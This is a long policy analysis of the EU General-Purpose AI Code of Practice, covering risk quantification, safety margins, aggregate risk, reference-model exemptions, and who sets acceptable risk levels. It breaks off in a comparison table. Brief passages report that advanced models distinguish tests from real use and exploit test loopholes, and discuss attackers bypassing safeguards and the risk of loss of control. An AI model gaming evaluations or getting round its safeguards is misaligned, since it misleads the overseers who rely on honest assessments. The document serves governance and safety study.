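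An earlier and simpler study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had similar difficulties. The researchers invited 20 experts to estimate how AI would affect a criminal group's chance of successfully developing and using malware. Only seven answered every question, and some understood the question differently from others. The estimates suggested that the models of the time might raise the likelihood of success by 5 to 10 percent.

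Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They also assumed that attackers had full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting round its safeguards or by modifying an openly available model, so their results don't measure the residual risk that a provider needs to judge. A provider would have to add its own estimate of how often safeguards fail. In the worked example, changing that estimate changes the result from €8 million to €800 million.

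### Whether AI risk can be quantified

Critics of quantification point first to the lack of an accident record for AI. Engineers can estimate the risk of a chemical plant or a reactor without such a record by working from the failures of ordinary parts. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 did so, and Jackson and colleagues say it inspired their own work. But a reactor has known parts and a limited number of ways to fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that established methods are of limited use for the most advanced AI, which performs many kinds of task in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

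The lack of data is more serious for some risks than for others. Cyberattacks happen every day, so estimates for ordinary cybercrime can start from known losses, although attackers reveal little about failed attempts and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Ziosi and colleagues note that loss of control has no relevant historical record. An estimate for ransomware and one for loss of control could look equally exact in a Model Report even if the second rested almost entirely on judgement.

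Unlike valves and pumps, attackers also react to what defenders do. Murray and colleagues cite the criminal group Cl0p, which used to encrypt its victims' data as well as steal it but now increasingly just steals it. In the worked example, if someone published a reliable way round the model's safeguards and half of all attackers began using it, the added expected damage would rise from €80 million to €400 million without any change to the model. Updating estimates often, the usual remedy proposed, helps only if providers notice the change in time. The nine cyber models also omit new defences, on the assumption that attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders, so their estimates could be too high or too low.

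Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can also hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. Errors multiply when an estimate combines several steps. If experts put the chance of success at 60 percent for each of five steps in an attack when the true chance was 50 percent, they would overestimate the chance of the whole attack succeeding by a factor of about 2.5.

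Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people might both call an attack "unlikely" without realising that one expects 1 percent of attackers to get past the safeguards and the other expects 10 percent. If they write down their figures, they can discuss the difference or run a test to settle it. This is a good argument for using numbers during the analysis, whatever format the provider uses for the final result. It is a weaker argument for reporting a single figure, and a provider could avoid much of the false precision by giving a range and its assumptions.

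*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can argue that an AI system is safe, points out that an existential catastrophe would seem to have infinite severity. Multiplying infinity by any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, so every model with even a tiny chance of causing such a catastrophe would be unacceptable, and its developer would be tempted to call the probability zero. A provider could avoid this problem by reporting the probability that harm will exceed a given amount, which Murray and colleagues think decision-makers may prefer anyway. For example, it could estimate the chance of more than a million deaths without assigning a severity to human extinction.

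Ziosi and colleagues say that discrimination and violations of human rights are hard to express on any scale, even one that uses words instead of numbers. Gasiola and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that assessors can combine numbers with the protection of fundamental rights if they consider the severity of a harm first.

Companies may also choose the inputs that suit them. Koessler and colleagues warn that a fixed limit gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, and that uncertainty makes such estimates easy to defend. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and expect it if the companies regulated by the Act choose the method themselves. One remedy is to have different people assess different parts of a pathway, so that none of them could easily steer the final result. For a biological attack, separate assessors could estimate the chances that someone would have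 the idea, obtain the material, produce enough of it and release it.

Estimates in words are at least as easy to manipulate in this way. If a provider's estimate assumes that only 1 percent of attackers will get past its safeguards, the AI Office can question that figure and ask for the test results behind it. The Code requires providers to explain their assumptions about how people will use a model, whichever format they choose for the estimate. But it does not require a figure for any of those assumptions, so a provider that has worked only in words may have no figures to give.

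## The safety margin and the decision to proceed

Once a provider has tested a model and estimated its risks, it has to decide whether to proceed. Under the simplest rule, a model may go ahead if its risk is below a single threshold. Koessler and colleagues also describe rules with two thresholds. A risk above the upper one is unacceptable under any circumstances, and a risk between the two is acceptable only with specific safeguards. The Code allows either kind of rule, but the provider must leave a safety margin between the assessed risk and the limit.

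### What the margin has to cover

Under Measure 4.1, the margin must be "appropriate" for the risk and allow for three possibilities:

- the model may change, for instance by becoming more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment may be wrong, as similar ones have been in the past;
- the safeguards may fail, because someone gets round them or switches them off.

A model can become more capable without further training if its provider gives it extra tools or more computing power for each answer. An assessment can also understate an ability if testers do not find the instructions that bring it out. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, which can add to the error. A provider that cannot find qualified outside evaluators must account for the extra uncertainty.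 It must also test its safeguards under attack and consider how likely they are to become less effective.

The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. METR's template repeats the three grounds without adding a figure, and xAI has adopted similar wording in its framework, according to *Silent Revision* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often left safety margins out of their frameworks.

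### Safety factors in engineering

Engineers have long used a similar allowance, the safety factor. If a bolt has to carry 10 kilonewtons and the safety factor is 4, they choose a bolt that should hold 40. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) gives 4 or more as a typical factor for fasteners on critical structures. It also proposed a "margin of safety" for AI, a month before the Code's first draft. Developers would show an acceptable gap between their current model and a plausible version with dangerous capabilities. The Code's drafters may have known of this proposal, but the final chapter does not mention it, and the concept is common in engineering.

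The safety factor for a bolt is based on measurements. Manufacturers pull samples apart to learn how much their strength varies, and engineers can measure or calculate the loads. AI providers have no comparable data. The nearest equivalent is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which the Code gives as an example of what the margin should reflect. A provider could record how far each earlier model exceeded its test results after release, and base the margin on the largest gap. But a new model may differ from earlier ones more than one steel bolt differs from another.

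Test scores also don't scale as simply as loads. Halving the load on a bolt halves the force it carries, but a model that solves half as many hacking tasks is not necessarily half as dangerous. Dividing a test-score threshold by 4 would therefore have no clear meaning.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a tier for cyber offence begins at a 50 percent success rate on a set of hacking tasks. Below the tier, the provider considers the risk acceptable without extra safeguards. A new model scores 40 percent. The provider believes weak testing may have understated its score by 5 to 15 points, and later improvements may raise the score by as much as 5 more.

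Low assumption: 40 + 5 + 0 = 45 percent

High assumption: 40 + 15 + 5 = 60 percent

The model passes under the low assumption and fails under the high one, and the Code does not specify which the provider should use. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that the true figure is at least 50 percent. A provider that chose the low assumption would probably be wrong, but it could still report that it had included a 5-point margin. The AI Office would then have to argue that 5 points was not "appropriate".

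The provider would have less room to choose a convenient margin if it fixed the figure before testing. For example, with a margin of 20 points, it would treat any score of 30 percent or more as reaching a tier set at 50 percent. The Code requires the Framework to explain how the provider will use its tiers, but it expressly requires details of the margin only in the Model Report, which the provider completes after seeing the results.

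If the provider treats the model as having reached the tier, the model needs safeguards, and these need a margin too. The provider might accept the risk as long as no more than 5 percent of attempts to bypass the safeguards succeed. If testers succeed in 3 percent of attempts, the model would be within the limit by 2 points. That margin would offer little protection, because one published attack method could raise the rate to 20 percent within days.

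### Proceeding, restricting or withdrawing

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may develop a model, use it or place it on the market only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must mitigate and reassess them, and restrict or withdraw the model where necessary.

The same duty applies if the provider can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable. If a provider plans to give its model new tools next month and expects them to make the risks unacceptable, it cannot wait until they do. Acting early is especially important for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because a recall cannot remove the copies people already have.

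The Code defines "use" as use by the provider or anyone else. A company that uses an unreleased model to work on its own software therefore also needs to find the risks acceptable. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about decisions on internal use than about public releases. They cite researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack internal rules for these decisions.

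The Code has fewer checks on internal use than on release. Until the full pre-release assessment, the provider can rely on lighter tests at points it chooses, unless the results show that more is needed. METR's template, for example, suggests testing at each doubling of effective computing power and before the model runs significant internal operations. Because the Model Report is due only at release, the AI Office may never receive one for a model that stays inside the company.

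Measure 4.2 is difficult to apply literally to development. A provider must not continue developing a model with unacceptable risks, but training the model to refuse dangerous requests, which is one way to reduce those risks, is also development. The most sensible reading is that the provider must stop work that increases the risk and may continue work that reduces it, though the Code does not state this explicitly.

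### Justifying the decision

Measure 7.2 requires the provider to justify in detail, in the Model Report, why the risks are acceptable. The provider also describes how it reached its decision and what part the findings of independent evaluators played. If the AI Office allows the provider to send the full report late, the interim report must still contain this justification.

The report must also list what would undermine the justification. In the worked example, the list might include a new way of prompting the model that raises its score by 10 points, or a published method for getting past the safeguards. A provider that has named such an event in advance would find it harder to dismiss it later as unimportant. If the provider deliberately changes the model in a way that seriously undermines its justification, it must complete a new full assessment before releasing the change.

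The result resembles a "safety case", the reasoned argument for safety that companies write in other hazardous industries. The Code does not use the term, but some AI companies had already begun to write safety cases for particular risks. Ziosi and colleagues question how well the method suits AI, because engineers developed it for mature technologies and it cannot rule out unknown risks. Companies in other industries often also have to show that they could not reasonably have reduced the risk further, which Measure 7.2 does not require.

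### Overall systemic risk

Risks that are acceptable separately can add up to a large one, which is why the provider's duty to judge the "overall systemic risk" matters. Suppose that a provider accepts a yearly chance of catastrophe of up to 1 percent from each of five risks, and that its model is exactly at the limit for all of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

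1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9 percent a year

A provider that would have rejected a 2 percent chance from any single source has accepted more than twice as much in total.

The total also depends on how the risks are connected. If the five catastrophes could only happen together, after the model was stolen, the chance of at least one would be just 1 percent. One harm can also lead to another, for instance if a model that has escaped human control carries out cyberattacks. The Code's appendix on the nature of systemic risks mentions such chain reactions but does not explain how to count them.

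Ziosi and colleagues mention methods that other fields use to combine risks, including weighted sums, in which assessors multiply each risk by its importance and add the results, and more complex methods that allow for connections between risks. Little research has examined whether these methods work for advanced AI. Its possible harms include financial losses, deaths, discrimination and loss of public trust, so choosing the weights means deciding how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of another. A single total also does not show which risk is responsible for it. In their own frameworks, the companies mostly judge risks one at a time and often give no explicit rule for the total.

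METR points out that the Code requires some process for judging aggregate risk but does not prescribe one. Its template lists three possible starting points. A company could set a limit for a severe outcome, such as a 10 percent yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It could describe severe outcomes that it must avoid, or it could combine the likelihood and impact of each risk into an overall measure. A limit on infrastructure damage covers several causes at once, but it does not help a company compare a power cut with a manipulated election.

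Some established methods allow trade-offs between risks. Under the "globally at least equivalent" principle in IEC 31010, a company may accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. The Code appears to rule this out, because it requires each risk to be acceptable on its own. A provider could not make up for a model's dangerous biological abilities with better protection against cyberattacks.

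A provider might still declare the overall risk acceptable whenever each separate risk is acceptable. This would make the overall judgement pointless, and the argument is weak because individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one, as in the example of five risks of 1 percent each. Measure 4.1 does not expressly forbid this approach, but the provider would have to justify it to the AI Office.

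### Similarly safe or safer models

Providers release many models that differ little from earlier ones, and repeating every check would take time without revealing much. Hugging Face welcomed a measure in the third draft that avoided duplicate work on derived models. Appendix 2 of the final text has a rule for "similarly safe or safer" models, and this rule does not require one model to derive from the other.

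The provider starts by choosing a "safe reference model" for a particular risk. This model must either have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025, or have passed a full assessment and had its Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the model, and is presumed to if it developed the model itself. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe the model's risks are unacceptable.

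The new model then has to meet three conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different way it could cause the harm. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. Minor gains in ability are allowed if they do not materially increase the risk. There must also be no known differences or other reasonable grounds that point to a material increase in risk. The provider has to include a wide enough safety margin in these comparisons too.

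The provider of a model that qualifies still has to determine that the model's risks are acceptable and explain the comparison in the Model Report. But it can skip the independent external evaluation for the risk for which the model qualifies, and it does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the regular six-monthly updates of the report.

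The rule resembles GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation that stands for "globalement au moins aussi bon" (overall at least as good). As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Under GAMAB, the comparison determines whether the system is acceptable, whereas under Appendix 2 it determines only which checks a provider can skip. The chapter does not mention GAMAB, and the drafters could easily have arrived at their rule by trying to avoid duplicate work.

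### The problem of a moving baseline

GAMAB is one way of judging marginal risk, the difference between a new system's risk and a chosen baseline. The argument for this approach is strongest when the new system adds little. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a downloadable model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain.

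The main objection is that the baseline can rise. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every comparison may look harmless while the total risk grows. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and add that AI companies use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns of a slippery slope and advises against comparing a new model with every model already available, because some widely used ones lack sufficient safeguards and can cause significant harm.

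Appendix 2 limits, but does not remove, the risk that small gains add up across successive models without an external evaluation. Suppose a reference model scores 30 percent on the hacking tasks and each successor scores 2 points more than the last. If the provider dismissed each gain as minor and used each model as the reference for the next, the tenth successor would reach 50 percent without an external evaluation. On a strict reading, the provider could not do this, because a reference model must have completed the full assessment and each successor would have skipped part of it, but the Code does not explicitly rule it out. The provider would also have to compare every model with the tiers the provider had set, so the tenth successor would reach a tier set at 50 percent regardless of the reference model, unless the provider had raised that tier in the meantime.

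Models from before July 2025 are a weaker baseline in one respect, because they need not have passed any assessment under the Code. But their abilities are fixed, so over time providers can use them to exempt only models well behind the frontier. If a serious incident shows that a reference model was not safe, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the checks it skipped. During that time, it must still keep the newer model's risks acceptable.

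The conditions also compare only one model with another. If ten companies each released a model that added €80 million of expected damage a year, as in the earlier cyberattack example, each model could still be as safe as its reference. Together, the ten could add €800 million a year if each helped different attackers. The AI Office could notice this from the Model Reports, but the Code sets no limit on the total.

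The Code's security rule depends more on what other companies release. Under Commitment 6, a provider does not have to protect a model against theft if a more capable model is available for anyone to download. This has some logic, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But the downloadable model does not have to meet any safety condition, so one company's reckless release could free providers of weaker models from their security duties under the Code.

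Providers can also build marginal risk into their own acceptance criteria, to which the conditions in Appendix 2 do not apply. Microsoft's framework considers how much a model adds to the abilities of existing tools, including downloadable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. If a competitor released a dangerous model without safeguards, Microsoft's next model would appear to add less risk, even though the public was in greater danger.

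## Who should set the acceptable level

A provider that chooses its own risk tiers, safety margin and baseline largely decides how much danger the public has to accept. No draft of the code set a numerical limit on risk. In the published submissions, companies complained much more about reporting duties and outside testers than about risk tiers, and most civil-society groups argued about which risks needed a limit rather than who should set it.

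### A common scale and a common level

The second draft came closest to setting a common limit, with a shared scale and a reference to AI Office guidance on the unacceptable level. Neither the scale nor the unacceptable level had to be numerical. The AI Office could have described five levels of cyber risk in words and declared the fourth unacceptable for all providers.

The quantitative performance indicators in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* did not set a limit either, because they measured the provider's work rather than the risk it accepted.

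Providers could also have stated their limits on a common scale and still disagreed about how much risk to accept, just as France and Germany both measure driving speed in kilometres per hour but set different speed limits. The AI Office would then have seen which provider accepted the most risk.

ACM Europe TPC, the European policy committee of a professional society for computer scientists, was one of the few respondents to address the tiers directly. In January 2025 it recommended defining them by the frequency and severity of harm, as companies do when they manage operational or cyber risks. For example, a tier might begin at one attack per century that causes €1 billion in damage. Like the Oxford proposal for tiers of expected harm, this would require someone to estimate the harm first.

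### What providers and trade associations asked for

Some of the most detailed company comments are in Germany's public lobbying register. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* gives the shared views of several unnamed providers. Google's German subsidiary filed it and sent it to the digital ministry on 25 February 2025, according to the register entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025).

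The companies called giving outside evaluators deep access to their models a "red line" and objected to repeating evaluations every six months. They also said the Code should not dictate internal reporting lines or audit functions. They did not mention Measure 4.2, the rule on risk tiers.

Their most relevant comment was that signatories should commit only to "considering" guidance the AI Office had yet to write, not to following it. They proposed this wording for the commitment on serious incidents, but they complained about future guidance in general, and Measure 4.2 also relied on such guidance. If providers had only had to consider the AI Office's view of unacceptable risk, they would still have decided for themselves what was acceptable.

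Microsoft's German subsidiary filed two papers, according to the register entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which it sent to the economy ministry in February 2025, Microsoft objected to committing a fixed percentage of engineering hours, arguing that this could lock in current methods instead of encouraging new techniques and automated tools.

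Microsoft's April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, called the science of evaluating AI "nascent" and asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional. Microsoft also wanted harmful manipulation removed from the compulsory list of risks, because it considered manipulation especially hard to measure before a model becomes part of a product. The paper mentioned the acceptance step only in a complaint that too many commitments overlapped.

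An omission from a short paper is weak evidence of what a company thought. Google's register entry also lists a 102-page document that it sent on 15 January, the deadline for comments on the second draft, and Microsoft's lists a ten-page document from the same day as its first paper. Still, if these companies had seen the common scale as a serious threat, they would probably have listed it among their main objections.

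Other large providers left less evidence of their views on acceptable risk. Meta's German subsidiary asked for a pause in applying the whole AI Act, according to the register entry *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2026). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI voiced support for the finished Code, but their support does not show what they had asked for during drafting.

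Trade associations concentrated on paperwork and clarity. Twelve of them wrote in an open letter that the third draft's reporting duties were still too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. In May 2025, industry groups asked for "clarity, workability and simplification" in a joint statement published by EuroISPA (2025), which represents internet service providers. When the final text appeared, the German association Bitkom (2025) complained that the assessment duties were very extensive but vaguely worded. A company that has to guess what an official will consider "appropriate" may well prefer a clear limit, provided the company can meet it.

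Even some advocates of light regulation wanted shared methods. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that wanted the Code to focus on promoting AI, advised the AI Office to take its risk categories and assessment measures from the international AI community.

### What civil-society groups and Hugging Face asked for

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted the Code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties. That is the only demand in its register entry, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025). Independent testers can check whether a model meets a limit without necessarily influencing where that limit is set.

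The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the safeguards in the third draft were considerably weaker than those in the first. It thought the Code largely drew on what companies already did or had promised to do, but it saw considerable value in making these practices a shared standard and hoped later versions would be stricter. It also argued that testing, monitoring and transparency would cost only a small fraction of what companies spend on computing power to train their models.

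Hugging Face came closest to disputing the companies' right to decide. In its comments on the first draft, it objected that a few developers had chosen, framed and measured the risk categories "without external scrutiny or scientific consensus". It wanted people outside the companies, such as the AI Office's scientific panel, to direct research on risks and safeguards, partly to reduce conflicts of interest.

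Commenting on the third draft, Hugging Face pointed out that developers could define "harmful" and "manipulation" themselves, although their commercial interests might conflict with public health. Yet it welcomed the rule on acceptance criteria, which also let developers set their own limits. Hugging Face has its own interest, since it hosts openly available models and feared that compulsory work on poorly understood risks would favour large companies. Like Microsoft, it wanted harmful manipulation off the compulsory list.

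### The fundamental-rights objection

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, had already asked the drafters to weigh likelihood as well as severity. In its comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) argued that the drafters were neglecting current harms to people's rights. The third draft then moved risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy to an optional list.

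CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) shows most clearly how this change affected acceptable risk. For every compulsory risk, a provider had to define a tier it considered unacceptable. CDT welcomed this because it made companies draw red lines. But a provider that did not select discrimination as a systemic risk needed no red line for it. Outside assessors would not have made up for this omission, since they only had to examine the risks the provider had selected.

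CDT traced the change to a narrow reading of the AI Act, under which a systemic risk must result from a model's high-impact capabilities. The companies behind the joint position paper had used the same reading a few weeks earlier, arguing that large-scale discrimination was not specific to such capabilities and depended heavily on how other firms used the model.

CDT replied that the most advanced models also increase harm because so many products build on them. A model that screens 2 million job applications a year would wrongly reject about a thousand times as many people as an equally biased one that screens 2,000, but a capability tier does not measure that difference.

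It also cited research on African-American English which found that, as models grew larger, they could become both better at understanding the dialect and more prejudiced against it. Some harms to people's rights may therefore grow with capability, so even the narrow reading does not justify excluding all such harms.

CDT found gaps in the other laws that the drafters thought were better suited to these risks. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to a firm that builds a recruitment tool, for example, but redesigning the tool may not remove a bias in the underlying model. Under the Digital Services Act, only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess risks to fundamental rights.

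5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) also warned that providers could refuse to tell European firms about optional risks they had not selected for assessment. CAIDP, a digital-policy organisation that took part in three of the four working groups, argued that making assessment of these risks optional contradicted Article 56 of the Act.

The final text only partly addresses the objection. Risks to fundamental rights are among the five types that every provider must consider, but a provider can conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk and set no limit for it. If it does identify discrimination as a systemic risk, it can base the limit on criteria other than capabilities. The objection is therefore stronger against how providers select risks than against the tiers.

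### The case for criteria set by providers

The best argument for leaving the limit to providers is that nobody yet knows what a sound common limit would be. Between August and October 2024, researchers asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds for advanced AI. Their report, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), still describes it as unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. A bad limit set by officials would apply to every provider, but if providers set their own, one company's mistake need not spread to the others, and officials can compare the results.

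But companies have to choose their limits with the same immature science. Hugging Face drew the opposite conclusion from it, namely that people outside the companies should direct the research. Separate limits can also leave the public exposed to the least cautious company. Suppose that four providers each accept a 0.1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe and a fifth accepts 2 percent. If every model is at its provider's limit and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

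1 − 0.999⁴ × 0.98 = 2.4 percent a year

The other four providers could do little to lower the total, because even if they eliminated their own risks, it would fall only to 2 percent. If the fifth provider used the same limit as the others, the total would be only 0.5 percent.

Providers can also argue that their models differ too much for one rule to suit them all. One company may sell access to a few vetted laboratories, while another lets anyone download its model. A single capability threshold could be too strict for the first or too lenient for the second.

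These differences affect the size of the risk and the best way to reduce it, but they do not explain why the public should accept more danger from one company than from another. Under a common limit on expected harm, the company with vetted customers could use lighter safeguards because its model would be less likely to cause harm. Differences in benefits are a better reason for different limits. A model that speeds up vaccine research may justify more risk than one that writes advertisements. However, a provider earns money from either model, so it is poorly placed to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for the benefits.

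Detailed rules can also lock in current practice, as Microsoft argued about engineering hours. It asked for "outcome-oriented" measures instead. This is a good argument against prescribing methods, but a limit on risk is itself outcome-oriented because it lets the provider choose its methods.

The argument is stronger against a limit based on a particular test, since models may soon master the test. The AI Office would have to revise such a limit often, so signatories would have agreed in advance to limits they had never seen. The companies had reason to be wary of that, but the AI Office could have reduced the problem by consulting them before each change, and a company that disliked the result could have left the Code and shown compliance in another way.

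A strict common limit might also have discouraged companies from signing. Torchio and Goodger of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, report in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025) that companies repeatedly said they would not sign a Code with strict measures on copyright and risk. Meta did refuse to sign. But companies outside the Code must still comply with Article 55, and CSET expects the Code to indicate how much rigour the authorities want from them too. A clear limit could therefore have influenced even companies that refused to sign.

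### The case for common criteria

A company that sets its own limit has a conflict of interest, because it earns the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the harm. According to CSET, assessments before the Code took effect found that AI companies had almost never defined their thresholds for acceptable risk. They could therefore wait until release, when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest, to decide how much risk to impose on society.

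The Code requires providers to set their criteria in advance. This makes it harder to relax a limit after a bad result, but a provider that expects such a result can choose a lenient limit from the start.

People who want companies to set their own limits can reply that officials have interests too. The EU wants AI companies to invest in Europe, and companies seeking a lenient common limit would have to persuade only one office. If they succeeded, that limit would apply to everyone and carry official approval. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, had a similar worry about the whole Code. He warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that US technology companies might turn it into a document that merely legitimised existing practice. Officials could reduce this danger by publishing the limit and their reasons for it. Companies also have a more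 direct interest in a lenient limit than officials do.

Common criteria would also make companies easier to compare, which would help the AI Office because it has few staff. They would also help companies that want to be careful. If one provider delays a model for three months to meet a strict limit, it may lose customers to a competitor with a looser one. With a common limit, both would have to wait.

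Companies can measure the same tier differently, as with METR's eight-hour threshold, so the AI Office would have needed common tests as well as a common scale. This would have added work for its small staff. But even an imperfect scale could have revealed large differences, such as one company accepting a hundred times more risk than another.

Who has the right to decide also matters, because most people whom a cyberattack or a biological weapon could harm have no say in how an AI company is run. National authorities set the acceptable risk for chemical plants on the public's behalf.

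The AI Office's staff are not elected either, and the Commission appointed the drafters as experts, not as representatives of the public. The European Parliament and the Council could have set a limit in the AI Act but did not. Legitimacy is therefore a stronger argument for a limit in legislation than for one in AI Office guidance. Officials could also ask the public directly. The researchers who surveyed the 166 experts also held a public consultation to gather views the experts might have missed.

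### Evidence of who influenced the text

Large technology companies had better access to the drafting process than many other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, concluded that the companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Torchio and Goodger add that US officials tried to influence the Code, and that experts in the working groups complained that the process became much less transparent from around the third draft. They conclude that industry won significant concessions, particularly in the last few months.

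None of these sources links lobbying to the disappearance of the common scale. In their *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*, the drafters said they had incorporated feedback from providers and civil society, but did not say which changes came from which group. They may also have dropped the scale because nobody had agreed on a unit, or because the AI Office had no guidance ready.

The treatment of discrimination shows that timing alone is weak evidence of the companies' influence. In their joint position paper, the companies asked the drafters to take discrimination off the compulsory list, and the drafters did so in the third draft, two weeks after Google sent the paper to the German ministry. But the drafters had already raised the question in the feedback form for the second draft. The companies' answer may have encouraged them, or they may have been about to make the change anyway.

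Companies also influenced the Code by writing safety policies first. Hugging Face suggested that the first draft's risk categories appealed to drafters looking for consensus because several large developers had already published policies on the same topics. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the Code largely follows existing practice.

### What the final text gave each side

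| Issue | What respondents wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | The Future of Life Institute wanted it to be compulsory; Microsoft wanted it to be optional | Compulsory, with exceptions such as the one for "similarly safe or safer" models |
| Harmful manipulation | Microsoft and Hugging Face wanted it off the compulsory list | Still compulsory |
| Discrimination | The joint position paper wanted it off the compulsory list; CDT wanted providers to have to assess risks to fundamental rights | Not one of the four specified risks, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights |
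| Near misses | Microsoft wanted no duty to track or report them | Providers take them into account but need not report them separately |
| Unit for risk tiers | ACM Europe TPC wanted frequency and severity | Capabilities, with a separate estimate of probability and severity |
| Future AI Office guidance | The joint position paper wanted signatories only to consider it | No explicit reference to guidance on the unacceptable level |

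Providers kept the right to decide how much risk is acceptable. In return, they must set measurable criteria in advance and justify them to the AI Office. They can change these criteria later if they record the reasons and inform the AI Office. CSET considers the advance commitment critical because it stops providers from adjusting their tolerance shortly before a release, which slightly overstates its effect.

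Industry reactions to the final text were mixed. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, welcomed its "additional flexibility", according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed the Code but criticised its effect on European competitiveness, as Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reported.

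Torchio and Goodger call the result an acceptable compromise. For the next review, due by 2027, they propose adding discrimination to the list of systemic risks and making providers share interim Model Reports before release, but they do not propose a common limit on risk.

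## What signatories have defined and how it can be checked

The limits companies have published for cyber offence mostly describe what a model can do. OpenAI and xAI have published some figures, but these do not set a maximum acceptable probability for a given amount of harm. The AI Office can demand the test results and pass marks behind a limit, but it has no common figure to compare them with. Its best argument against a lax limit is usually that the provider's methods fall short of the "state of the art".

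### Voluntary policies and regulatory documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary safety policy and a separate document for regulators. The voluntary policies are better known, but companies do not always set their criteria for the Code in them.

For example, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has thresholds for four dangers: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. It has none for cyber offence, which Anthropic addresses in its Frontier Compliance Framework, published shortly before SB 53, a Californian transparency law, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic describes the framework as a tiered system that covers cyber offence and serves "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements".

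OpenAI's undated *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of its Framework under the Code and also covers the Californian law. OpenAI names ISO 42001, the management-system standard for AI, and METR's proposal for "Responsible Scaling Policies" among its influences, but does not list ISO 31000. OpenAI therefore acknowledges borrowing directly, but only for its own rules, not for the Code itself.

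The separation matters because Anthropic has changed its voluntary commitments. It used to commit to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, but dropped this in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It now recommends safeguards for the whole industry that it cannot promise to follow alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance centre GovAI, argues that it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

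The Code makes no exception for a provider with reckless competitors. A signatory can take them into account only through its own criteria, by judging how much its model adds to existing risk.

Anthropic, a signatory, currently sets its own limits but would prefer something closer to a common criterion. It thinks third parties should decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate, partly because one company's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

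### Cyber offence at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum reported that all its member companies had published frameworks that treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but acknowledged that setting and evaluating thresholds for this risk can be challenging. The table compares OpenAI's regulatory document with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

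| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
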